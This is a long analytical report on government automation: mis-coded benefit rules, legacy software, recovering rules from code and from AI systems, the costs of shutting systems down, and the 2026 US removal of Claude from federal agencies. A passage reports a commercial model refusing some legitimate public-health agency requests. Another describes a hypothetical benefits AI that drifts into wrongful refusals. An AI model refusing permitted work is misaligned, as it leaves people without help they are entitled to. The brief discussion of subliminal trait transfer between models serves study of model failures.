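Programmers can also get a rule wrong when the law is clear. In the US state of Colorado, state programmers wrote the eligibility rules for several benefits into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) counts more than 900 incorrect rules that programmers put into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer whose income exceeded a limit that did not exist in law. Another gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. Altogether, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

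According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers who code wrong rules into benefits systems do so mostly by mistake or inattention. Citron shows how easily this could happen with food stamps. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, but the limit had six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

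Software can even impose a rule by leaving an option off the screen. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed this. Eligibility workers couldn't make an exception, because there was no other way to apply. Anyone who later searched the code would not have found a rule against these relatives.

Colorado's caseworkers reviewed the system's results before issuing decisions, but they missed a great many errors. When they spotted a wrong rule, they couldn't change it, so they entered fictitious data to make the system produce the right answer. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The programmers took about two years to correct the rule on cancer patients, although newspapers had reported the error.

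The workarounds would make Colorado's rules harder to reconstruct. In some cases, the wrong rule in the tables and the false facts in the file cancelled each other out, and the applicant got what she was entitled to by law. Someone who read only the code would conclude that the state had refused her. An AI system trained on the files would learn from facts that a caseworker had made up.

Still, people could check Colorado's mistakes. The programmers kept release notes describing their corrections, and Citron could compare these with the federal regulations that the old rules had broken. She thinks less dramatic distortions in other systems would be more likely to stay hidden.

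The state continued to have trouble processing benefits. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for food stamp errors, and a county worker could have to go through 80 screens for a moderately complex application.

### Old code and the people who can read it

A legacy system is old software, still in use, that few people can maintain or change. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) identifies the 11 worst of the systems that 24 US federal agencies said they most needed to modernise. These were 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated programming languages. The systems were chosen because they were the worst, so the figures don't describe federal software in general.

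Two of the 11 systems process taxes at the Treasury. They are 59 and 51 years old and are written in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions. The Treasury could buy new computers when it needed them but kept the programs, so the oldest hardware in either system was a year old.

An old program can calculate tax correctly for decades. Its age becomes a problem when parliament changes the law and hardly anyone can change the code. GAO reports that agencies have had difficulty finding people who know the old programming languages and may have to pay them extra. Replacing the programs is also slow. By February 2025, agencies had modernised three of the ten critical systems that GAO singled out in 2019.

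Britain has a similar problem. About 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). This is a rough figure from a survey in which about 15% of respondents couldn't estimate the size of their legacy estate. The department says maintaining old systems often costs three to four times as much as maintaining modern ones, citing the tax authority's COBOL contracts as an example.

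Many of the people who understand government software don't work for the government. The British public sector spent £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. Of that, 55% went to contractors, consultants and companies that run its systems, and less than 20% went to permanent staff. A contractor in central government costs about three times as much a year as a civil servant, but departments hire contractors partly because limits on staff numbers make it hard to hire permanent staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology blames this reliance on contractors for a loss of institutional knowledge.

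Over two or three contracts, a ministry can lose the ability to specify what it buys. When the invented agency first automates, its officials have decided claims by hand, so they can write a specification and recognise a wrong answer. Ten years later, the agency needs a new system and most of those officials have retired. It asks the supplier to describe the present system, uses that description as the specification for the new one, and tests whether the two give the same answers. If the old program counted the cleaner's 40 weeks as 16, the new one must do the same to pass. By the third contract, the agency can still compare prices and speeds, but nobody there can tell whether 16 was ever right.

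There is some evidence that British departments are well along this path. Only 28% of respondents to the government's survey thought their organisation could monitor its suppliers and get good performance from them. The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) concludes that departments too often fall short of good practice in digital purchasing. According to the trade publication The Stack, the auditors also said that departments often sign contracts "without sufficiently understanding the complexities posed by the existing environment".

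To return the work to staff, the agency needs the same knowledge it would need to write a good contract. If it can't specify its rules for a supplier, it can't put them in a handbook for new caseworkers either.

### How three researchers rebuilt the French income tax

France provides the best evidence that people can recover rules from code. Its tax authority calculates income tax with a program in M, a language created for that purpose in 1990. In 1995 the authority needed a feature that M couldn't express, but it lacked the expertise to extend the language, so it added a layer of C code that grew to 35,000 lines. By 2018 the M rules ran to 92,000 lines. When members of the public requested the program under a freedom of information law, the authority published most of the M rules but not the C layer.

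Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko describe how they rebuilt the calculation in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020). They first had to work out what statements in M meant, which took more than a year. For example, a box that a taxpayer leaves blank is not the same as zero. Blank plus 5 is 5, but blank times 5 is blank, not zero. To round a positive amount, the program adds 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5 before dropping the decimals, so 10.49996 becomes 11 rather than 10.

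The researchers worked out much of this from outside the tax authority by entering invented tax returns into its public online simulator and revising their account of M until it gave the same results. This persuaded the authority to take them seriously, and it let them read the source code of its M compiler in its offices, provided they took no information away. Their reconstruction then matched the old program on every case in the authority's private test suite, and the authority approved it as a replacement. In 2020 Merigoux and colleagues expected it to process all French returns within a few years.

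This is strong evidence that a few capable people can recover rules from code that its owner could barely maintain. It helped a lot, though, that the authority owned its code, had a collection of test cases and eventually cooperated. M was also easier to analyse than most languages because its programs can't loop indefinitely.

They recovered what the program did, which may differ from what the law requires. If a programmer had misread the tax code in 1993, the new version would repeat the mistake and pass every test. But lawyers can argue about a mistake once they can read it. In *Programming Languages and Law*, Grimmelmann (2022) similarly expects the project to let people understand and debate French tax law in new ways.

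AI could make such work much faster. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) presents a language model trained specially on COBOL, which did substantially better than general-purpose models at writing COBOL and at translating between COBOL and Java, a more modern language. The researchers tested their own model, partly on a benchmark they had built, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test. Experienced COBOL developers also found the model useful for modernisation, but the researchers still concluded that human oversight and knowledge of the wider system are essential.

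Translating the program into Java wouldn't by itself do much for the cleaner, because the new version would still divide her working days by five. It would be more useful to have an AI model list every point in the code where a programmer settled something that the statute leaves open. AI models have improved at programming so quickly that reading old code may soon be the easy part. Somebody with legal knowledge and authority would then have to decide which of several thousand choices to keep.

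### When there is no code to read

Some agencies may no longer write their rules into software. Ho, Martin and colleagues mention in *Evaluation as Due Process* that a US state agency claimed its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, no programmer wrote those rules in a decision table, and no release notes record later corrections.

The invented agency's system has the same problem. If an investigator got access to everything, she would find the prompt, which is the set of written instructions that the system receives with each claim, and it would correctly include an instruction to wait for foreign records. She would find the weights, billions of numbers that the supplier adjusted during training, none of which has a label like "foreign records". She would also find the past decisions that the system looks up to treat similar claims alike, which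 by now include tens of thousands of wrong refusals. In practice, the system follows a rule that is roughly "refuse if the records will take a long time", but that rule isn't written down in any of these places.

She could still look for the rule by experiment, as the French researchers did. She would take an old claim, change one fact at a time and record each decision. If the system approves a claim when the records arrive within a week and refuses an otherwise identical one when they take three months, she has found the rule, or something close to it. A computer could run thousands of these tests overnight.

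This is harder than probing a tax simulator, because a disability claim is a pile of letters, medical reports and notes of telephone calls rather than a form with fixed boxes. Even if only 30 yes-or-no facts mattered, there would be more than a billion combinations, so the investigator has to guess which facts to vary. An experienced caseworker would probably test the time spent waiting for a foreign pension authority early. Someone who had never had to wait for one might test age, diagnosis and nationality, find nothing and conclude that the system was fine. The system may also decide the same claim differently on two runs, and the supplier may update it before the investigator has finished.

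Her description would probably be incomplete even if all went well. Suppose she writes a handbook that leads caseworkers to the same decision as the system in 99% of claims. They would still reach a different decision in 50,000 claims a year. Some of these will be the system's mistakes, and others will be unusual claims that it decided correctly for reasons she didn't discover.

Agencies also lost unwritten rules before AI, when caseworkers retired. Nobody can ask a retired caseworker to decide 10,000 slightly different claims to work out which rules she applied, but an agency can test an AI system this way for as long as someone keeps a working copy. This suggests that recovering rules from an AI system would be harder than recovering them from COBOL but easier than recovering them from a retired caseworker. However, the agency would need access to the system, and a supplier that owns the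 weights may refuse it or may already have deleted the version that decided the claims.

The agency could also give up on recovering the old rules and write a new handbook from the statute and the court rulings. That would improve the handling of claims with foreign records, where the old rule was wrong. But it would also discard thousands of harmless choices, such as how to count a week, that applicants and their advisers had come to rely on. And the agency would have trouble finding the people it had wrongly refused, because it would need to know how the system went wrong to pick them out of the files.

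### Hiding a rule and looking for it

To measure how well such rules can be recovered, researchers could plant some. They would build two systems that decide the same benefit, one in ordinary code and one as a trained AI agent, and give both the same ten departures from the statute. One departure might count a part-time week as a fraction of a week. Another might refuse any claim whose records take longer than a month. Separate teams that don't know about the departures would then each examine one system and write a handbook of the rules they find. Some teams would get the code, and the others would get the agent's weights, prompts and past decisions, along with a copy to experiment on.

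The researchers would count how many of the ten departures each team found. They would have caseworkers decide 1,000 new claims with each handbook and compare their decisions with the system's. Half of the teams should include someone who has handled such claims, and the other half should have only engineers and AI tools.

If the teams found nearly all the departures in both systems, an agency would mainly have to secure access and pay for the work. If they found them in the code but not in the agent, a government that replaced its old software with AI agents would lose a way to recover its rules that it still has with COBOL. If only the teams with an experienced caseworker succeeded, the agency would need to keep such people just to find out what its own rules were.

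AI models' ability to work with old code should be tested separately on a real system, preferably without the supplier's involvement. The French income tax would no longer be a good choice, because Merigoux and colleagues put their solution online in 2020 and the models have probably trained on it. A tax authority with an unpublished program and private test cases could give the rules, without a manual, to both an AI model and a human team. It could then see whether either reaches a full match in less than the year or more that the French researchers needed just to understand the language.

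## Services that cannot be interrupted

An agency that has recovered its rules and found people to apply them still has to switch from the AI system to human staff while handling new claims and making payments on time. Pensions, wages and benefits are due on fixed dates, and so are the bills people pay with them. If a pension doesn't arrive on the first of the month, the pensioner may miss her rent. The invented benefits agency's wrong refusals also hurt people badly, but they attract little attention. If the minister switches off the AI system, however, nearly every applicant will have to wait, and newspapers will report it within days.

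Late payments cause trouble quickly. In 2026 the outsourcing company Capita fell behind in running the British civil service's pension scheme, which has 1.7 million members, and left thousands waiting for payments and retirement quotes. Members of parliament questioned the company in October, and a minister called its progress "abysmal". In November its chief executive stepped down and its shares fell by around 70%, according to LBC's *Capita boss steps down after Civil Service pension scheme failures*. A minister who saw this happen would hesitate to cause a larger delay on purpose, even to end a serious injustice.

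### Horizon after the judgment

Horizon is ordinary accounting software, not AI, but it is the clearest case of a government-owned body that kept using a system after a court had established its faults. The British Post Office began replacing paper accounts with it at about 14,000 branches in 1999, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. The supplier was ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed. Subpostmasters, who run the branches, soon saw shortfalls in their accounts that they couldn't explain. The Post Office made them repay the money and prosecuted many of them, using Horizon's figures as evidence.

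Around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. The public inquiry linked the Horizon system to 13 suicides. By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*).

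In 2019, after 550 subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found that Horizon, the Post Office's IT system, contained "bugs, errors and defects". It also found a material risk that the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, as The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* recounts. The branches kept using Horizon because they had no other way to work. It combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. Without it, a branch would struggle to accept a parcel or pay out cash, and many counter staff had probably never kept paper accounts, which had disappeared two decades earlier.

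The Post Office had been trying to replace Horizon since before the judgment. It hired IBM in 2015 but abandoned that project, and in 2022 it scrapped another that relied on Amazon's cloud (Eastern Eye, *Post Office IT head resigns amid Horizon delays*). In 2021 its chief executive, Nick Read, promised branches a modern system but warned that the move would take time because services had to continue "without interruption". The Post Office planned at the time to leave Fujitsu in 2024 and bring the work in-house (Computer Weekly, *End of the road for Post Office IT system that destroyed lives*). Five branches were piloting a new system by August 2024, but the Post Office then dropped its in-house project over the cost. It planned instead to spend £492 million on outside suppliers (TechRadar, *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*).

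The Post Office also kept delaying its exit from Fujitsu. A Post Office notice from 2021 extended the contract to March 2024, with an option for another year. Two further extensions took it to March 2026 and then to March 2027. In *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall* (2024), which the inquiry published, Walton, the head of Fujitsu's Post Office account, pressed the Post Office to prepare to leave. He complained that it was concentrating on getting an extension and had not yet appointed someone to manage the exit.

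The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) gives the official case for the latest extension. Horizon is written in outdated versions of programming languages, and its parts are hard to change separately. Changing supplier quickly would cause problems in moving the data and "threaten continuity of service". The extra year costs £41 million and brings the total value of the contract to nearly £2.5 billion, about three times the original figure.

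The Post Office had a reason to make the change sound as hard as possible, because procurement law let it extend the contract without competition only if it could show technical or economic obstacles to changing supplier. The obstacles were real, but some were avoidable. A government spokesperson blamed past under-investment for the continued use of Horizon, and the letter from Fujitsu also suggests poor planning. The Post Office couldn't switch Horizon off in 2019 because services had to continue, but that doesn't explain why it had no replacement seven years later.

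The Post Office has made more progress in 2026. In June it signed a contract with the consulting firm Accenture, which will run Horizon day to day and build the back end of its successor. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* says that knowledge and "key people" will move across from Fujitsu. The Post Office also signed a contract for the new counter system, after a third delay reported in Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). The contract is worth £141 million, according to the supplier, OneView Commerce (2026).

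In late 2026 the Post Office announced that it had agreed dates for a handover from Fujitsu in summer 2027. Its technology chief, Paul Anastassi, had said in February that every trace of Horizon would be gone by 2030, and probably earlier (Computer Weekly, *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step*). In August, though, detailed timelines for the branches were still being prepared (Post Office, *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*). If the 2030 date holds, the branches will have used Horizon for about eleven years after the judgment.

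The worst harm from Horizon was the wrongful convictions, which came from the way the Post Office used the system's figures. The convictions stopped years before the High Court's ruling, but branches still use the software to sell stamps. A benefits agency could similarly let its AI system continue to approve claims but require a person to check any refusal of a hard claim before it takes effect. That would mean about 800 checks a day instead of 20,000, although the agency would need people able to do them.

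### The queue after a full stop

Suppose the minister switches off the whole system anyway, and that the agency has enough staff for half of the 20,000 daily decisions. Each day another 10,000 claims go undecided. After 125 working days, or half a year, the queue is

(20,000 − 10,000) × 125 = 1,250,000 claims

That is more than the US Social Security Administration's backlog of first-time disability claims in September 2026. Suppose the agency then gets enough staff to decide every new claim and 2,000 old ones a day. Clearing the queue takes

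1,250,000 / 2,000 = 625 working days

or two and a half years. The queue would therefore last three years, although the shortage of staff lasted only six months.

If the agency decides claims in the order they arrive, the longest wait would be about 62 working days, or three months, for people who apply roughly three months after the switch-off. The average wait over all three years would be about 31 working days. Because 15 million claims would arrive in that time, claimants would wait a total of about 465 million working days.

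Leaving the system on for the same three years would produce 225,000 wrong refusals, or 2.7 billion euros of harm at the 12,000 euros per refusal assumed earlier. The queue created by a full stop causes about 469 million working days of waiting. If a day of waiting costs the average applicant more than about 6 euros, the stop does more harm over those three years than the wrong refusals it prevents. The stop looks better over ten years, because it prevents 750,000 wrong refusals and the queue lasts only for the first three years. The threshold then rises to about 19 euros a day. A minister who faces an election within three years therefore has a reason to leave the system running, even if she takes full account of the harm it does.

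These figures make a full stop look easier than it would be. The agency needs 5,000 caseworkers on the first day and 11,000 half a year later, which is 1,000 more than it employed before automation. With exactly 10,000 it could keep up with new claims, but the queue would never shrink. An agency that had let most of its caseworkers go could not train replacements nearly fast enough to meet this need.

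Returning only the 1,000 hard claims a day to staff would be far less disruptive. Even if they could decide only half of those claims for the first 125 days, the backlog would be a twentieth as large, at 62,500 claims.

### Working by hand in Ireland and Costa Rica

Governments rarely choose to switch off a vital system, but ransomware attacks have forced some of them to. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. On 14 May 2021, Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health care, shut down all its IT systems to contain the damage from an attack with ransomware called Conti.

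Doctors and nurses wrote their notes on paper. Laboratories phoned urgent results to the wards or sent them by hand, and many hospitals couldn't look up earlier scans. To keep emergency care going, hospitals cancelled less urgent work, and in some areas appointments fell by as much as 80%. The attackers released a decryption key within a week, although the government had refused to pay. The health service still needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems, and staff had to enter the paper records afterwards. The service's chief executive, Paul Reid, put the immediate cost at 100 million euros or more and thought the total, including better security, could reach 500 million.

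Conti also attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, in April 2022. The ministry shut down its systems for tax, customs and public employees' pay. It postponed tax deadlines, and customs officers cleared goods with paper forms while containers piled up at the ports. The main tax and customs systems came back in June, after about two months. Businesses estimated their losses at around 30 million dollars a day, but that figure probably reflects the disruption of the first days, and much of the trade was delayed rather than lost.

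The Costa Rican government reused earlier payroll data to keep paying its employees. This worked for people whose pay hadn't changed, but thousands of teachers, whose hours and posts change often, got too little or nothing, and some protested in the streets.

Ireland and Costa Rica both kept essential services running for months without their usual software, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reverse automation. They also had no warning, whereas a minister who plans a reversal can print the forms and train people first. But both countries still had staff who knew the work. The Irish computers stored and transmitted information, while doctors decided how to treat patients. Costa Rica's customs officers could inspect a container and work out the duty without the ministry's network, though slowly. The invented agency's computers make the decisions, so switching them off removes the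 decision-makers as well as the records. Even experienced staff lost up to 80% of their appointments, so an agency with few caseworkers should not count on handling half its claims.

### Changing over without a full stop

An agency can avoid most of the queue by bringing people back while the AI system keeps working. The safest way is to run the two in parallel, with caseworkers and the system deciding the same claims for a time and the agency comparing the results. Applicants get their answers on time, and the comparison exposes mistakes by both the system and the new caseworkers. But the agency must hire everyone before it can switch anything off, so during the overlap the example agency would pay 900 million euros a year instead of 100 million. A finance ministry will want to cut the overlap short, which is risky if the agency's contingency plan is as untested as the one for Phoenix.

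Parallel running can also go on for too long. Britain's police still use a national database from 1974, which the government originally meant to finish replacing by 2020. Six years after that date, it pays for both the old system and its successor, according to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*. Maintaining the old system for another year costs £9.5 million. The ministry consulted the market, got no replies and dealt directly with Fujitsu. The ministry expects to retire the database around the end of 2027, but the maintenance contract ends in March 2027.

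A cheaper approach is to change one region at a time. If the invented agency has ten regions of equal size, each needs 1,000 caseworkers, and those who start in the first region can help train the others. The Post Office also plans to introduce its new counter system in phases. But if the agency converts one region every six months, the last one waits five years. Over those five years, the system makes about 206,000 wrong refusals, compared with 375,000 if nothing changes. Two women with the same foreign employment record would also get different answers because they live in different regions, and a court might object to that. Starting with the regions that have the most cross-border workers would reduce the harm sooner.

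If the agency pays first and checks later, applicants do not have to wait for money. Suppose that when the system refuses a hard claim, the agency pays the applicant 1,000 euros a month for three months while a person checks the claim. Of the 800 people a day who get this money, 300 are entitled to it and 500 are not. Payments to those 500 come to 375 million euros a year, less than half the 900 million euros of harm from wrong refusals.

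The agency then has to decide whether to ask for the money back. If it does, it will be billing people who have already spent the money, as Australia and the Netherlands did with terrible results. If it doesn't, more people who know they aren't entitled may apply. This method also works only for decisions that can be corrected with money. An inspector can't let a restaurant open and wait three months to check whether its kitchen is dangerous.

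The government could also freeze the rules, so that caseworkers have to learn only one version of the law. If it stops the supplier's updates as well, the system won't drift any further, though it will keep refusing 300 people a day. A freeze is easy to promise for six months but harder to keep for three years, because benefits have to rise with prices, courts reject some of the old rules, and a new government may have won an election by promising to change others. Each exception means changing the old software and retraining the new staff at the same time.

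Even a careful changeover can create a new need for continuity. In February 2026 the Post Office gave Accenture a contract for back-office systems without competition. It explained in its notice that the tools behind those systems lacked documentation, and that only Accenture could keep the service going while enabling another supplier to take over. It had given much the same reason for keeping Fujitsu.

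### What a day of waiting costs

Whether stopping the whole system is ever justified depends heavily on how much harm a day of waiting does, and researchers could measure that harm without switching anything off. Some benefit offices are slower than others because they have more staff vacancies, not because their applicants are different, so researchers could compare the rent arrears, debts and hospital visits of similar people who waited 40 days and 100 days. If a day of waiting costs much more than 19 euros, the example agency should not stop its whole system, even if it looks ten years ahead. If a day costs less than 6 euros, fear of the queue is a weak reason to leave the system on.

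It would also help to know how much work staff can do by hand when a system fails. Outages happen often enough to provide evidence, even without drills. After each one, an agency could publish how many cases its officials decided per day, how many of those decisions were wrong, and how many of the officials had decided cases in the previous year. If staff who normally only monitor the software still handled half the usual volume, keeping services running would mostly take planning and money. If they handled a tenth, the invented agency would have 2.25 million claims waiting after 125 working days, and the work could realistically be returned to staff only gradually.

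## Is replacing one AI with another enough?

Bringing caseworkers back takes years, so the minister may prefer to buy another AI system. Some people would say that the agency never needs to rehire caseworkers, because if several companies sell systems that can decide claims, it can replace one that has drifted, as it would replace a bad contractor.

Replacing one AI system with another would be easier than going back to caseworkers. Running two AI systems side by side for a year would cost the invented benefits agency 200 million euros, compared with 900 million for running one alongside 10,000 caseworkers. The new system could decide all 20,000 claims on its first day, so no queue would form, and the minister wouldn't have to ask the finance ministry for any posts. But replacement is enough only if the agency can make the switch and the new system is better than the old one. In 2026 the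 US government provided a large test of such a switch.

### The order to remove Claude

The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic did not consider Claude safe for either purpose. The Pentagon held that no supplier could veto military decisions, and that a supplier demanding such limits was a national security risk.

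On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from sensitive systems.

The courts have disagreed about this. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it left agencies free to choose other suppliers. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two courts applied different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation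 by "any person". The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems, but the California ruling against the wider ban still stands.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

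### Days at the Treasury, months at the Pentagon

The Treasury switched most easily. About 100 of its engineers had used Anthropic's products to write code. They moved to tools from OpenAI and Google and began testing one from xAI. A spokesman told reporters that the move had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Treasury secretary had publicly backed the ban, so his spokesman was unlikely to report trouble. But the claim is plausible, because a programmer can open a different assistant and soon see whether its code runs.

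Thousands of people at the State Department use its chatbot, StateChat, to summarise, draft and translate. The department had built StateChat on several models, so it removed Claude without shutting the chatbot down. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*, citing Reuters, reports that the department switched within days to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an outdated model. The department may have had to accept worse answers as a result.

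The health department had given Claude to all its staff only in December, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. It disabled their access at once, then told its divisions to identify which of their other systems depended on Claude, but not to change them yet. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude on the day of the announcement and expected no disruption, because it had barely started.

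The Pentagon took much longer. It missed the original deadline at the end of August and confirmed only on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran.

The missed deadline makes the Pentagon look slower than it was. The California court had blocked the ban in March, and a government lawyer said in late July that the Pentagon meant to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wins Court Challenge To US Supply-Chain Risk Label*. But the court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could lawfully have continued the removal throughout.

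Some use may even have continued after October. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a television interviewer asked the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities". That doesn't rule out other uses, though an offhand answer in an interview is weak evidence.

### What slowed the Pentagon down

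The Treasury's engineers used Claude as a separate tool, but the Pentagon had it inside Maven, its platform for organising satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Maven's supplier, Palantir, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of the platform's prompts and workflows. To remove Claude, Palantir had to connect another model and rebuild parts of its software, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the order, which made it a bad time to change software that analysts relied on.

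Security certification takes time too. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon reported that it had finished after about seven months, so his estimate may have been too high. But by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. And in some cases, staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel instead of switching to another AI.

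Many users also didn't want to switch. Some thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's model often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. This was reasonable, since the government's procurement agency put Anthropic back on its lists after the March ruling.

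Managers at the invented agency would have a similar reason to delay a replacement, because they would be giving up a system that is excellent by the ministry's measures.

An agency also has to know where it uses a model before removing it. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies, and about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's inventory mentioned neither, despite the department's 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through a security company, which accessed it through Amazon's cloud.

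The removal is good evidence that agencies can change AI suppliers within days or months, especially when they have planned for several models. But it is poor evidence about correcting drift, because the dispute was over what the Pentagon could use Claude for. Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Claude could in future "degrade as new data is introduced", but Anthropic's government customers had praised the model's performance. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Changing suppliers ended the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic, but the Pentagon understood the new models no better than the old one.

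The agencies had also kept their staff. An analyst who lost Claude could use a spreadsheet instead because she knew which question she was trying to answer, but the invented agency has no analysts. Staff can also tell a supplier when its system goes wrong. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem without anyone replacing the model. The officials knew what they needed and could complain, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may not realise that she should complain.

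### How a new system can copy the old fault

Suppose the minister ends the contract and asks other suppliers to bid. The agency needs to compare their systems, and the easiest way is to run them on old claims and see how often each one reaches the recorded decision.

The drifted system wrongly refuses 300 of each day's 20,000 claims. A new system that decided every claim correctly would disagree with it on those 300, and so score 98.5% for agreement. One that repeated the old system's errors but differed from it on a random 1% of claims would score 99%, so the agency would buy that one instead.

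The Pentagon has a better method. Before it approves a new Claude model, it compares the model's answers with those of earlier models and with human responses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. After eight years of full automation, the invented agency has no recent human responses, and its earlier model is the one it wants to replace.

The bidders may also train their models on the old system's decisions, because by then it has decided 40 million claims and any supplier would want that many examples. A model trained on those decisions will also learn to refuse claims with foreign records, whichever company builds it.

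The replacement might also pick up less obvious habits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers generated by another model, and it acquired some of that model's preferences, such as a fondness for owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins. That is a reason to replace a faulty system with another company's model rather than the same company's next version.

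Changing companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes, though. Suppliers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, chance would produce about 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Exam questions differ greatly from disability claims, and those models are now old, so the 60% figure may not apply to current models handling claims. But it would be unwise to assume that a second supplier's errors are independent of the first's.

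The agency could avoid much of this by giving bidders the statute, the court rulings and claims that caseworkers decided before automation. It would also need a set of hard claims for which people had worked out the right answers from the original records. In a test of 300 such claims, a system with the old fault would get about 90 wrong. Working out the answers for that many claims would take about 15 experienced caseworkers one month, if the foreign records had already arrived. Replacing the system could therefore spare the government from rehiring 10,000 caseworkers, but it would still need a few who can tell which system is right.

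### When an earlier version is good enough

Rollback works best when one update caused the fault. If the supplier installed a bad version last month, the agency can restore the previous one and lose only a month of other changes. The agency needs a way to recognise the bad update, but it doesn't have to run a tender for a new supplier.

The California court found it undisputed that a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems can't change by itself, and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down from outside. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon tests before using. An agency with a similar arrangement can refuse an update or keep the old model until it trusts the new one.

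Replacing one AI with another doesn't help with faults that were there from the start. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought that Anthropic's having trained the model and being able in theory to supply updates was enough to justify designating it a supply chain risk. Any supplier has the same influence over its model, including those that replaced Anthropic.

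Gradual drift is harder to roll back. Suppose the invented agency's supplier installed 24 monthly versions, and each added about 12 wrong refusals a day. Restoring last month's version would leave nearly all of the 300 daily wrong refusals. Restoring the first version would remove them all, but if new laws had since changed the right decision on 100 claims a day, the agency would make 100 mistakes a day instead of 300. If the laws had changed it on 400, the agency would make more mistakes than before the rollback. The agency could add the new rules to the old version's instructions, but someone would have to test whether it applied them properly.

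The agency would also have to restore the older collection of past decisions that its system searches, or the old model might start copying the wrong refusals.

An agency can also go back to an old version only if that version is still available. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, as Harris and Cho recount. It brought them back after the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. For up to two and a half weeks, no customer could have gone back to either model. An agency can guard against this by keeping its own copy of the model or a second supplier, if its contract allows.

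### Comparing replacements

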